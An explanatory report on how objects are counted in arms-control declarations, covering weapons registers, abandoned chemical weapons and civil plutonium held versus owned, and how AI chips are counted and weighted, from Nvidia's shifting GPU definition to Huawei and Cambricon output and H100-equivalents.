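The launchers that are counted in category VII are added to the missiles in a single total, which loses more information. A sale of 4 launchers and 96 missiles gives the same total as a sale of 96 launchers and 4 missiles. The first buyer could fire 24 missiles from each launcher, while the second would have no missiles for 92 of its launchers. The total of 100 counts each object only once, but it is a poor guide to what either buyer can do.

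This happens in returns published by the OSCE, a security organisation whose members include the United States, Russia and most of Europe. The returns use the same categories, and one country reported that its armed forces had 6,169 battle tanks and 6,476 "missiles and missile launchers". These numbers can't be compared directly, because a missile, unlike a tank, can be used only once. Readers also can't tell how many of the 6,476 are missiles. Another return makes the difference clear by describing each export, listing 7 missiles for Australia, 8 for Japan and 3 guided missile launchers for Germany.

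Descriptions help only if they are specific. In its return to the United Nations Register for 2010, Belgium reported exporting 25 items to Estonia and described them only as "Mistral", a French anti-aircraft weapon consisting of a missile and a reloadable launcher. Belgium listed them under a subcategory for portable anti-aircraft weapons. The Register's guidance tells governments to report complete weapons and separate launchers in that subcategory, but they may leave out missiles sold without a launcher. If Belgium followed the guidance strictly, all 25 items were complete weapons or launchers. Under the same guidance, a country that already has launchers could buy hundreds of missiles for them without any appearing in the Register.

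Most transfers should appear in the Register twice, once as an export and once as an import. Governments report the two on separate forms, so readers can check one against the other, but adding them together would count most transfers twice. The two may not match for a given year even when every government reports honestly. Belgium records a transfer when the equipment leaves the exporter's territory or arrives in the importer's. If every country did this, a missile shipped in December that arrived in January would be in one year's exports and the next year's imports.

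### Whose plutonium is it?

Two countries sometimes have good reason to report the same object. The OPCW defines abandoned chemical weapons as those that one country left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the second country's consent. The country that left them pays for their destruction, and the country where they lie must cooperate. Both must declare them, so adding their declarations would count each weapon twice.

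Civilian plutonium raises the same problem on a larger scale. Japanese power companies sent spent nuclear fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from the rest of the fuel, and much of that plutonium is still there. Britain and Japan can both reasonably report the plutonium held in Britain, because it is stored there but belongs to Japanese companies.

Nine countries agreed on a common form in 1997. It appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/549. Each country fills in four lines for separated plutonium on its territory: in stores at reprocessing plants, in manufacture, in finished fuel, and elsewhere. In the notes underneath, it gives the amount of this that belongs to foreigners. It also gives the amount it has "in locations in other countries and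 therefore not included above". With these notes, anyone can convert the total by place into the total by owner:

Owned = held in the country − foreign-owned + held abroad

*2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists 137.5, 0.4, 2.0 and 1.0 tonnes on the four lines for the end of 2024, a total of 140.9 tonnes. Of this, 24.1 tonnes belonged to foreign owners, and Britain had none abroad. Britain therefore owned 140.9 − 24.1 + 0 = 116.8 tonnes.

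Plutonium held abroad also used to affect Britain's total. Declarations compiled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004) show that at the end of 2003 Britain held 96.2 tonnes at home, of which 22.5 were foreign-owned, and had 0.9 tonnes of its own abroad. So Britain owned 96.2 − 22.5 + 0.9 = 74.6 tonnes.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, compiles the national figures in *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). The table uses these figures to show, in tonnes, where the plutonium in three countries was and who owned it.

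| Where it was, end of 2024 | UK-owned | French-owned | Japanese-owned | Other owners | Total held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 | – | 21.7 | 2.4 | 140.9 |
| France | – | 99.2 | 14.1 | 0.4 | 113.7 |
| Japan | – | – | 8.6 | – | 8.6 |
| Total owned | 116.8 | 99.2 | 44.4 | 2.8 | 263.2 |

The last column and the bottom row each add up to 263.2 tonnes. Mixing the two causes errors. Adding what Britain and France hold to what Japan owns gives 299.0 tonnes, which counts Japan's 35.8 tonnes abroad twice. Adding what Britain and France own to what Japan holds at home gives 224.6 tonnes, which leaves out all the foreign-owned plutonium.

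Two recent events each changed either the amount of plutonium a country owned or the amount it held, but not both. In February 2025 a British minister announced that a government agency would take ownership of 1.58 tonnes of Italian plutonium already in Britain. According to the statement, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 26th February 2025* (2025), the amount in the country would not change. By itself, the deal raises the British-owned total from 116.8 to about 118.4 tonnes and lowers the foreign-owned total by the same amount. Later that year, about 1.3 tonnes of Japanese plutonium went from France to Japan as reactor fuel. The amount held in Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, but the amount Japan owned did not change.

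An analyst with only totals by place would miss the Italian deal, and one with only totals by owner would miss the shipment to Japan. An analyst with both sets of totals could see that neither event created any plutonium.

The form also has a note for plutonium in international shipment. The sending country includes this plutonium in its own lines until it arrives, so a cargo at sea on 31 December is not missing from both countries' totals.

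The method works only if every owner or holder reports. Until at least 2003, Germany left the foreign-owned and held-abroad notes blank. It had 12.5 tonnes on its territory that year, but nobody could calculate how much it owned from its declaration. Germany now reports no separated plutonium at home. It still does not report what it has abroad, which IPFM says is believed to be less than 1 tonne. Italy never joined the nine, so its plutonium appeared only in the notes of the countries that stored it. China has not filed a declaration for any year after 2016.

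These gaps affect the world total. IPFM puts all declared civilian plutonium at about 379 tonnes at the end of 2024, which matches the sum of what each country held. The sum of what each declaring country owned is only about 376 tonnes, because it leaves out the 2.8 tonnes in the table's "Other owners" column. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives a similar reason for the difference between its estimate of the world's plutonium and the SIPRI yearbook's, which is that the two account differently for civilian plutonium that Japan does not own.

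Even complete declarations may not match exactly. One form of plutonium, about a tenth of the civilian material, decays into another element with a half-life of roughly 14 years. A store of 100 tonnes would lose about 5 tonnes of plutonium in that time. The Institute for Science and International Security said it was unclear whether countries allowed for this. If an owner did and the country storing its plutonium did not, they would report different weights for the same material. Countries also round to the nearest 100 kg, which is precise enough to check ownership but far too coarse to detect theft, since the IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb.

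### Columns, residual clauses and paired tables

Separate columns are best when one object sits inside another, as a bomblet does in a bomb or an AI chip in a rack. They keep the most information, and a reader who knows the type of bomb or rack can check one column against the other. But readers can still mistakenly add the columns together, especially once the figures appear in a headline. Using different units, such as shells and tonnes of agent, makes that mistake less likely.

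A residual clause suits objects that fit more than one category. People can add the resulting totals without counting anything twice, so the clause is useful when a treaty needs a single figure. However, everyone has to check the categories in the same order, and the count for a later category leaves out anything already placed in an earlier one.

Paired tables, one by place and one by owner, are meant for objects that two parties have a claim on. They require the most cooperation of these methods, since both parties must report for the same date and measure in the same way, but they are the only method that lets outsiders check one party's report against another's.

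The plutonium form combines all three. It has separate lines for plutonium at different stages, notes that link place to owner, and a residual clause in its fourth line, for plutonium "held elsewhere", which covers whatever the first three lines don't. The form counts each tonne only once, but the fourth line gives the least detail and contains 44.8 of the 49.4 tonnes in the US declaration for 2024. IPFM says that most of this plutonium is believed to be in weapon components, so the line probably overlaps with the count of plutonium pits from old warheads.

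## What counts as one AI chip?

Companies that sell AI chips have no agreed unit for counting them, unlike the countries that fill in the plutonium form, which all report in tonnes. A company can also change the unit it uses, as Nvidia did when it redefined "GPU" in March 2025. By January 2026 it had dropped the new definition for its next rack, although the number of chips in the rack never changed.

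### Nvidia's changing definition of a GPU

Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72 rack in March 2024. "NVL" refers to NVLink, the company's high-speed connection between chips, and "72" is the number of Blackwell chips in the rack. Each chip has two dies, so the rack has 144 dies. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* described the two dies in each chip as linked into "a single, unified GPU". When The Register, a technology news site, called Blackwell a chiplet design, meaning several dies that share a package, Nvidia argued in reply that the two dies acted as one GPU. TechRider.ro's *The Register*, a Romanian account of the site's reporting, describes the exchange.

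A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the opposite view. He told the company's March 2025 conference, "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong," according to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. He said the old usage had muddled the names of NVLink systems. From then on Nvidia would count each die as a GPU, however it was packaged, but he would not rename Blackwell.

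The next generation, Rubin, was due in a rack with 72 chips of two dies each, like Blackwell's, but Huang called it NVL144 under the new rule. He also showed a later rack, Rubin Ultra, with 144 chips of four dies each, and called it NVL576. From Blackwell's NVL72 to NVL576, the number of chips doubles and the number of dies quadruples, while the number in the name grows eightfold. Patel and colleagues joked that AMD should claim 64 GPUs for a server with eight MI300X chips, because each chip has eight small compute dies.

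Nvidia did apply the new rule to one Blackwell product. It counted the HGX B300 NVL16 server, which has eight modules with two dies each, as 16 GPUs, though it had counted the previous model, the HGX B200, as eight GPUs with the same number of modules and dies. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's high-performance computing business, told The Register that the count changed because the two dies in a B300 module had no direct link. A request from one die for data in the other's memory had to leave the module, go through a switch and come back. The dies in the more powerful GB300 rack kept their direct link, so Nvidia still counted each pair as one GPU.

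A direct link between two dies is a reasonable test of whether they make one processor, but Nvidia didn't apply it consistently. Rubin keeps Blackwell's basic two-die design, but Nvidia planned to count Rubin's dies separately.

Even the number of packages in a B300 server is uncertain. Patel and colleagues expected 16 packages with one die each, mounted in pairs on eight modules. According to TechRider.ro, The Register reported that the two dies share a package, which makes eight packages. ServeTheHome, a server review site, describes eight cooling towers that each serve two GPUs, which fits either version.

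The definition could also affect what customers pay. Nvidia charges $4,500 per GPU per year for AI Enterprise, its business software, so a licence for an eight-GPU B200 server costs $36,000 a year. The Register noted that the licence for a B300 server with 16 GPUs would cost $72,000 a year if the fee per GPU stayed the same. The B300 server is about 50% faster than the B200 server on 4-bit numbers and no faster at higher precision.

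Customers probably did not end up paying double. Scan's *NVIDIA PNY 1 Year DGX B300 (8x 288GB) Critical Support License*, a retailer's listing for a package that includes AI Enterprise, describes the server as having eight GPUs. A shop listing is weak evidence of how Nvidia bills large customers, though, and the sums involved are large. In October 2026 Huang mentioned a fee of about $2,000 per GPU per year for software that runs AI agents. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia discusses $2,000-per-GPU annual fee for software* describes a scenario where five million paid licences bring in $10 billion a year. If those licences covered five million two-die chips and Nvidia charged by the die instead, the same hardware would bring in $20 billion a year.

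Nvidia stopped using the die count in the Rubin rack's name before the rack went on sale. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that the name went back from NVL144 to NVL72 in late December 2025, and that Nvidia confirmed the change at the CES trade show soon afterwards. *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (Observer, 2026) reports that Rubin racks are now running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A "Rubin NVL144" in a 2025 planning document is the same rack as a "Rubin NVL72" in a 2026 delivery record. If Nvidia names Rubin Ultra by the same rule, the rack that Huang introduced as NVL576 will become an NVL144. The NVL144 label will then have referred to two racks, one with four times as many dies as the other.

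### One rack in six units

The table counts the contents of a single GB200 NVL72 rack in different units.

| Unit | Number in one rack | Contents of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rack | 1 | 18 server trays |
| Server tray | 18 | 2 CPU-GPU boards |
| CPU-GPU board | 36 | 2 AI chips and 1 CPU |
| AI chip | 72 | 2 compute dies and 8 memory stacks |
| Compute die | 144 | – |
| Memory stack | 576 | – |

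NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* specification lists 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 CPUs, and GIGABYTE, a server maker, lists 18 trays with two boards each. The memory stack count comes from chips of the same design. A film Huang showed in October 2025 describes 32 dies and 128 stacks going onto one wafer, which is four stacks per die, or eight per two-die chip. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, also gives eight for the B300.

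Someone counting trays from the outside could also get 27, because the rack has nine trays of network switches as well as its 18 server trays. Counting the CPUs along with the AI chips gives 108 processors.

The boards cause the most confusion, because Nvidia calls each one a "superchip". A reader who counts each superchip as one chip will find 36 in the rack instead of 72. The same mistake can halve an estimate based on revenue. HSBC put the price of a superchip at $60,000 to $70,000, or $30,000 to $35,000 per AI chip, so dividing Nvidia's revenue by the superchip price would give half the actual number of AI chips sold.

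### Six million dies and three million chips

When Huang announced in October 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells, he was counting dies, and each Blackwell chip has two. But in the same talk, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, he said that an NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs, which is a count of chips. Dividing 6 million by 72 gives about 83,000 racks, but the 3 million chips actually shipped would have filled at most 42,000.

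Huang also compared 4 million GPUs over the whole life of the previous generation, Hopper, with 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs. A Hopper chip has one compute die and the newer chips have two, so this is a fivefold increase in dies but only a 2.5-fold increase in chips, from 4 million to 10 million. Comparing dies has some merit, because Huang said that Blackwell has about twice as many transistors as the Hopper chip he was comparing it with, so a Blackwell die and a Hopper die are similar amounts of silicon. But the chip count is a better measure of how many devices a customer has to install.

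Epoch's own, lower figure of 2.54 million chips depends on estimates of Blackwell's revenue share and chip prices, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Epoch estimates Blackwell's share of Nvidia's AI computing revenue from Nvidia's comments to investors. It estimates the price per chip at $33,000 to $42,000 in a GB200 system and $38,000 to $49,000 in the newer GB300. The result is 1.6 million of the older Blackwell chips and 940,000 of the newer ones.

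Nvidia's revenue was too low for it to have shipped 6 million Blackwell chips. It took in about $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter that ended in January 2025, and $111 billion from all AI computing in the next three quarters. Even if all $122 billion had come from Blackwell, 6 million chips would have sold for about $20,000 each, far below any price that analysts have reported. Readers can try the same test when they are unsure whether a seller counted dies or chips.

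The gap between 3 million and 2.54 million is too large to come from rounding, since 2.54 million chips would contain about 5.1 million dies, which rounds to 5 million rather than 6 million. Epoch suggests it may have credited too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. Its model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, while Huang said 4 million. At about $28,000 each, the extra 300,000 would account for $8.4 billion, enough to buy roughly 215,000 Blackwells at Epoch's average price and close almost half of the gap.

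Epoch also suggests that its Blackwell prices are too high, perhaps because some customers bought cheaper versions of the chip. Its estimates imply total Blackwell revenue of about $100 billion. For 3 million chips, that is $33,000 each, the bottom of its range for the GB200. So Huang's figure is plausible only if customers paid less than Epoch thinks likely or bought more Blackwells and fewer Hoppers. Epoch left the difference unresolved, which seems fair because its model relies on guesses about prices.

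### Huawei's dies and chips

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The Ascend 910B has one compute die, and the 910C combines two dies of the same kind. Estimates of Huawei's output therefore depend heavily on whether the unit is a die or a chip, and more so as the company shifts production to the 910C.

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the whole Ascend range. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 1.2 million of those dies. If the other 400,000 all went into single-die chips, Huawei would make a million chips in total.

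Epoch's best estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 is about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.4 million dies. The plan for 1.6 million dies is therefore an increase of about 14% in dies, or 25% in chips. Comparing the 1.6 million planned dies with the 800,000 chips made in 2025 would make it look as if Huawei was about to double its output.

Analysts also disagree about 2025 itself. The table shows the estimates Epoch collected, with die counts calculated from chip counts.

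| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All chips | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1,458,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | 300,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1,400,000 |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 200,000 to 400,000 |

SemiAnalysis, the research firm that Patel runs, and Bernstein, a broker, differ by only 15% on the number of chips but by 39% on the number of dies, because SemiAnalysis thinks a larger share of the chips were 910Cs, which have two compute dies each. Its figure of 653,000 for the 910C is also about twice Bernstein's and Bloomberg's. Half of 653,000 is 326,500, which falls between their figures, but that isn't enough evidence to conclude that SemiAnalysis counted dies. Epoch treats the 653,000 as chips and trusts it more than the other two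 estimates because SemiAnalysis published much more detail. Analysts can also differ by a factor of two without any confusion over units. For 2024, the Financial Times put output of the 910B, which has only one compute die, at 200,000, while others put it at 400,000 to 450,000.

The US government's figure is much lower than all of these. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. The difference between counting chips and counting dies doesn't explain the gap with the analysts' estimates. Even if all 200,000 were 910Cs, which have two dies each, they would contain 400,000 dies, well under half of Bernstein's total. If Kessler meant dies, the number of chips would be even smaller.

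A difference in scope is a better explanation. Epoch suggests that the official figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Until the United States tightened its rules, Huawei got many of its dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had more than 2 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, according to government officials. He noted that this was enough for 1 million 910Cs.

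If Epoch is right that Huawei's chips for 2025 contained 1.4 million dies, and Chinese factories supplied 200,000 to 400,000 of them, the other 1 to 1.2 million could have come from the TSMC stock. Kessler's figure and Epoch's could therefore both be right, though this doesn't prove that Kessler left out chips with foreign dies.

Allen's million is an upper limit on what Huawei could build from that stock. Some dies are faulty, and joining two of them to their memory ruins others. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed at that stage, 2 million good dies would yield 750,000 working chips. Huawei also relied on imported high-bandwidth memory, which sets another limit. A company with dies for a million chips and memory for 600,000 can finish only 600,000. Simply dividing the number of dies by two ignores both problems.

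### Cambricon's mixed units

In its annual report for 2025, Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, reported making 127,673 units and selling 117,436. The precision is misleading because the totals cover every product line, from the Siyuan 590, a data-centre chip, to small "edge" chips that run AI inside other devices.

Epoch tried to separate the two using growth rates from the report, and calculated that Cambricon sold about 38,943 units in 2024 and produced about 25,042. Other analysts put shipments of the Siyuan 590 that year at 25,000 to 26,000, so Epoch took 25,042 as the number of 590s sold and assumed that the other 13,901 units were edge chips. Cambricon earned 6.54 million yuan from edge chips in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. It earned about 46,560 yuan for each 590, roughly a hundred times as much.

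For 2025, Epoch divided edge revenue of 3.39 million yuan by 471 yuan per chip and got about 7,200 edge chips. Subtracting these from the total of 117,436 chips leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

The figure of 25,042 is the weak point because it covers everything Cambricon made in 2024, presumably including some edge chips. Cambricon may also have sold more than it made by drawing on old stock of either kind. However, a separate check supports Epoch's number. Cambricon's largest customer, which many people believe is TikTok's owner, ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 chips, which is 80% of 25,042.

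The estimate of 590s sold in 2025 doesn't depend much on how many edge chips Cambricon sold. If it had sold none, the number of 590s would be only 7% higher, and if it had sold twice as many as Epoch estimates, the number would be 7% lower. Edge chips affect the growth rate more. Cambricon's total unit sales tripled between 2024 and 2025, while on Epoch's figures sales of the 590 rose 4.4-fold. Edge chips fell from more than a third of units in 2024 to only 6% in 2025, so including them hides much of the growth in data-centre chips.

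The word "unit" is also ambiguous. Cambricon's data-centre business sells complete servers as well as chips, and Epoch treats each unit as one chip. If some units were servers with several chips inside, Epoch's estimate would be too low.

The same problem affects forecasts. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 units for 2026, of which up to 300,000 would be the Siyuan 590 and its successor, the 690. Epoch mentions this breakdown in its text but assigns all 500,000 to those two chips in its summary table.

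### Dies, chips or racks?

Dies are the best unit for questions about the supply of silicon. A manufacturer like TSMC makes dies on wafers, and an official estimating how many AI chips Huawei could build has to start from the number of dies Huawei can get. Counting dies also makes it easier to compare Hopper with Blackwell, since Nvidia's dies have stayed close to the largest size that chip-making machines can print.

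Die counts work badly for comparing chips across companies. An AMD MI300X counts four times as much as a Blackwell because AMD builds its chip from smaller dies. Dies are also hard to inspect once they are inside a product. In a Blackwell chip, they sit under a heat-spreading metal lid, so an inspector would have to trust the model number or destroy the chip.

Chips are the better unit for most stockpiles. Suppliers quote prices by the chip, most estimates in this field use chips, and an inspector can pull out a tray and count them. A chip count also stays the same when a product's name changes. A Rubin rack had 72 chips when Nvidia called it NVL144, and it still has 72. If a record also gives the exact model, and the maker has published the design, anyone can work out the number of dies.

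A simple count of chips can hide large differences between them. It treats a Siyuan 590 the same as an edge chip that costs a hundredth as much, and it will treat a four-die Rubin Ultra the same as a two-die Rubin. A company that moved from Rubin to Rubin Ultra could halve its chip count while keeping the same number of dies. This is one reason analysts weight chips by performance.

Counting racks is the most direct way to measure what a data centre has installed. Racks are large, and each one needs its own power and cooling, so an operator is unlikely to lose track of any. If a site contains only GB200 NVL72 racks, multiplying the number of racks by 72 gives the exact number of chips.

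Counting racks is a problem because they hold different numbers of chips. For customers whose buildings couldn't cool a full rack, Nvidia also sold the GB200 as the NVL36x2, which spreads the same 72 chips over two racks. A thousand GB200 racks could therefore hold anything from 36,000 to 72,000 chips. Many other chips sit in eight-chip servers, and customers can fit different numbers of those into a rack. The problem may get worse with Rubin Ultra, because Patel and colleagues expect its data centres to put power supplies, cooling equipment and network switches in separate racks that hold no AI chips.

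## How can different AI chips be added into one figure?

Analysts usually add different AI chips together by weighting each type by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. For some chips, another weight would give a very different value. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export limits, is worth about 0.15 of an H100 by peak speed but 1.2 H100s by how fast it reads its memory.

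### H100-equivalents and TPP

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the H100-equivalent, or H100e, using each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers without sparsity, which engineers call its "dense" speed:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's dense 8-bit speed ÷ H100's dense 8-bit speed)

Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The same calculation works for older chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 147,645 of Nvidia's A100s to 46,554 H100e in one row of its data, or 0.315 each. The A100 does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 0.315 times the H100's 1,979 trillion.

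The unit expresses a mixed stock of chips as an amount of one familiar chip, as the 90% equivalent does for uranium. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It chose 8-bit numbers because it believes the big AI companies now use them for both training and inference (running a finished model).

Epoch AI's 2024 estimates used 16-bit speed and put Nvidia's sales from early 2022 to mid-2024 at the equivalent of about 3 million H100s. The switch to 8-bit speed makes no difference for most chips because, like the H100, they run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Google's TPU v4 is an exception. It performs 275 trillion operations per second in either format, so it counted as 0.28 of an H100 under the old definition and counts as 0.14 under the new one.

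The number format matters more for Nvidia's newest chips. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but only 1.6 times as fast on 16-bit numbers. That makes a Rubin equivalent to almost nine H100s at 8 bits and about four at 16 bits. As Rubins replace older chips, a total in H100e will become harder to interpret unless its author names the format.

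US export officials use a score called total processing performance (TPP), which avoids choosing one format:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number cancels the speed it gains from using shorter numbers. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits, with the difference due to rounding. If a chip's score still differs between formats, the US rules use the highest one, and they ignore sparsity.

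TPP and H100e rank most chips the same way. They differ on the B300, the later version of Blackwell, because its designers made it faster only on 4-bit numbers. It scores 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 at 4 bits and 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 at 8 bits, so it is worth 3.8 H100s by TPP and 2.5 by Epoch's definition of H100e.

### Six chips and a mixed stock

The table gives dense speeds in trillions of operations per second. Memory bandwidth is how much data a chip can move to or from its memory each second, here in terabytes (TB).

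| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 TB/s | 700 W |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 4.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| B200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 8 TB/s | 1,200 W |
| B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8 TB/s | 1,400 W |
| Ascend 910C | 780 | about 1,560 | – | 3.2 TB/s | – |
| TPU v7 | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 7.4 TB/s | – |

The B200 and B300 figures are for the versions in GB200 and GB300 racks. Epoch AI reports that these versions have speed ratings about 10% higher than the same chips sold separately. The H20's speeds follow from its TPP of 2,368. The figures for Huawei's 910C are the least certain. Sources put its 16-bit speed at 780 or 800, and Epoch assumes that its 8-bit speed is twice as high.

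Suppose a company owns 550,000 of these chips. The next table converts its stock into H100 equivalents under each measure, in thousands. For 4-bit speed, the table uses the 8-bit speed of chips without a 4-bit mode, since they can still run a 4-bit model in 8-bit mode.

| Chip | Number | 8-bit speed (H100e) | TPP | 4-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
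| H20 | 200 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 239 |
| B200 | 50 | 126 | 126 | 253 | 119 |
| B300 | 50 | 126 | 189 | 379 | 119 |
| Ascend 910C | 100 | 79 | 79 | 79 | 96 |
| TPU v7 | 50 | 117 | 117 | 117 | 110 |
| Total (rounded) | 550 | 578 | 641 | 957 | 783 |

The H20s contribute the least of any chip by speed and the most by memory bandwidth. The B200s and B300s contribute equally by 8-bit speed, but the B300s contribute 50% more by TPP and 4-bit speed. The total for the whole stock is 66% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

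The choice of measure can also change which of two companies ranks higher. A company with 200,000 H20s has less computing power than one with 50,000 H100s when measured by processing speed, but almost five times as much memory bandwidth.

Replacing B200s with B300s would not increase a buyer's H100e total, even though Epoch estimates that the B300 costs 10 to 20% more. The extra money pays for faster 4-bit computation and about 100 gigabytes (GB) more memory, neither of which Epoch's unit measures.

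### When an H20 beats an H100

Memory bandwidth matters because a chip running a language model has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory for each token it produces. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model produces them one at a time.

A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. An H100 can read all the weights about 48 times a second, and an H20 about 57 times. Each token requires about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. At peak speed, the H100 could do the arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second and the H20 for about 2,100. With a single user, both chips spend nearly all their time reading weights from memory, so the H20 is 19% faster.

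Companies usually serve many users at once, because a chip can read a weight once and use it for every user's next token. The H20 keeps its full lead up to about 37 users, when its arithmetic units become the bottleneck. The H100 catches up at about 44 users, and with 300 it would be almost seven times as fast as the H20.

This example leaves out the memory that each conversation uses. A 70 GB model leaves only 10 GB of the H100's 80 GB for 300 conversations, compared with 26 GB of the H20's 96 GB. The H20 may therefore stay competitive for longer than the simple calculation suggests.

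The advantage applies only when a model writes its answer. Chu and colleagues explain that when a model reads a user's prompt, arithmetic is the main limit because the chip can process many tokens together. Training is also mostly limited by arithmetic, so 0.15 is a reasonable value for an H20 used for training but a poor one for an H20 used to answer questions.

The choice of measure makes a large difference at national scale. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, according to Reuters. Those chips count as 150,000 H100s by speed or 1.2 million by bandwidth.

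Judging by prices, Chinese buyers seem to have cared about more than speed. Epoch's central estimates for 2024 are about $12,200 for an H20 and $28,200 for an H100. At the H100's price per unit of speed, the H20 would have cost only about $4,200. The difference is not clean evidence of how much buyers valued the H20's memory, though, because US rules barred them from buying Nvidia's faster chips.

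### What peak speed leaves out

In practice, chips run well below their peak speed. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43% of peak 16-bit speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s.

"Utilisation" can also mean the share of capacity in use at all. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official utilisation rate of 71.4% for China's computing facilities. If that means 71.4% of the chips were busy, and each busy chip ran at 40% of its peak, the facilities delivered about 29% of their peak.

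Nvidia's H100, H800 and H200 each count as exactly one H100e because they have the same peak speed for AI work. But the H800, an earlier chip for China, had less than half the H100's bandwidth to neighbouring chips. That bandwidth matters because a large model is spread over many chips, and each has to wait for results from the others. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100.

Software affects how close a chip gets to its peak performance. Programmers have spent many years tuning code for Nvidia's chips and much less time on Huawei's, so a 910C probably delivers less than 0.79 of an H100 in most real work. Better software could narrow the gap without any change to the hardware.

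Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference, but its dense speed is 35,000. The higher figure relies on a new form of sparsity, in which circuits skip zeros as they appear in the data. Unlike the older sparsity method, this doesn't force half of the values to be zero, so it shouldn't make the model less accurate, but the gain depends on how many zeros there are. Chu and colleagues expect the new feature to be used more widely than the old one, though they note that many engineers are sceptical and that the 50,000 may be pure marketing. Nvidia's claim that Rubin is five times as fast as the GB200 compares the 50,000 figure with the GB200's dense speed. Rubin's dense speed is 3.5 times the GB200's.

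Nvidia's B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at dense 4-bit calculations, but its 4-bit speed with the older kind of sparsity is the same, so someone comparing only the sparse figures would conclude that the B300 was no faster.

Peak speed leaves out a lot, but it is easier to verify than measured performance. It comes from the chip's specification, so once an inspector knows which chips are in a building and how many there are, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. Measured performance depends on the model, the number of users, the software version and the skill of the people running the test. An owner who wanted a low score could tune the system badly, and an inspector would struggle to prove it.

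I think that is a good argument for using peak speed in rules, but it works less well for chips whose makers publish little. Epoch found 16-bit speeds from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for different versions of Huawei's 910B. Three published figures for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 imply it is worth 0.26, 0.28 or 0.35 of an H100. An inspector would have to test such chips, though a short test of raw arithmetic is much simpler than measuring performance on real work.

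Peak speed alone is not enough to compare two different chip designs. Publishing memory bandwidth alongside H100 equivalents (H100e) would help, and readers can check it in the same chip specification.

### Megawatts and dollars

Companies often describe their data centres in megawatts and their spending in dollars. Converting either figure into computing power requires knowing which chips they bought. The table shows how much computing power the same money or electricity represents for each chip, using the ratings above and Epoch's prices (the middle of the range for the B200 and B300).

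| Chip | H100e per $1 billion of chips | H100e per 100 MW of chip power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 35,000 | 143,000 |
| H20 | 12,000 | 37,000 |
| B200 | 67,000 | 211,000 |
| B300 | 58,000 | 180,000 |
| TPU v7 | 194,000 | – |

A dollar spent on TPUs seems to buy 16 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on Nvidia's H20s. Part of the difference arises because Epoch values TPUs at what Google pays its supplier, Broadcom, but values Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit. Epoch plans to adjust its TPU prices as Google starts selling to companies such as Anthropic, so the same chip will have a different dollar value depending on who bought it.

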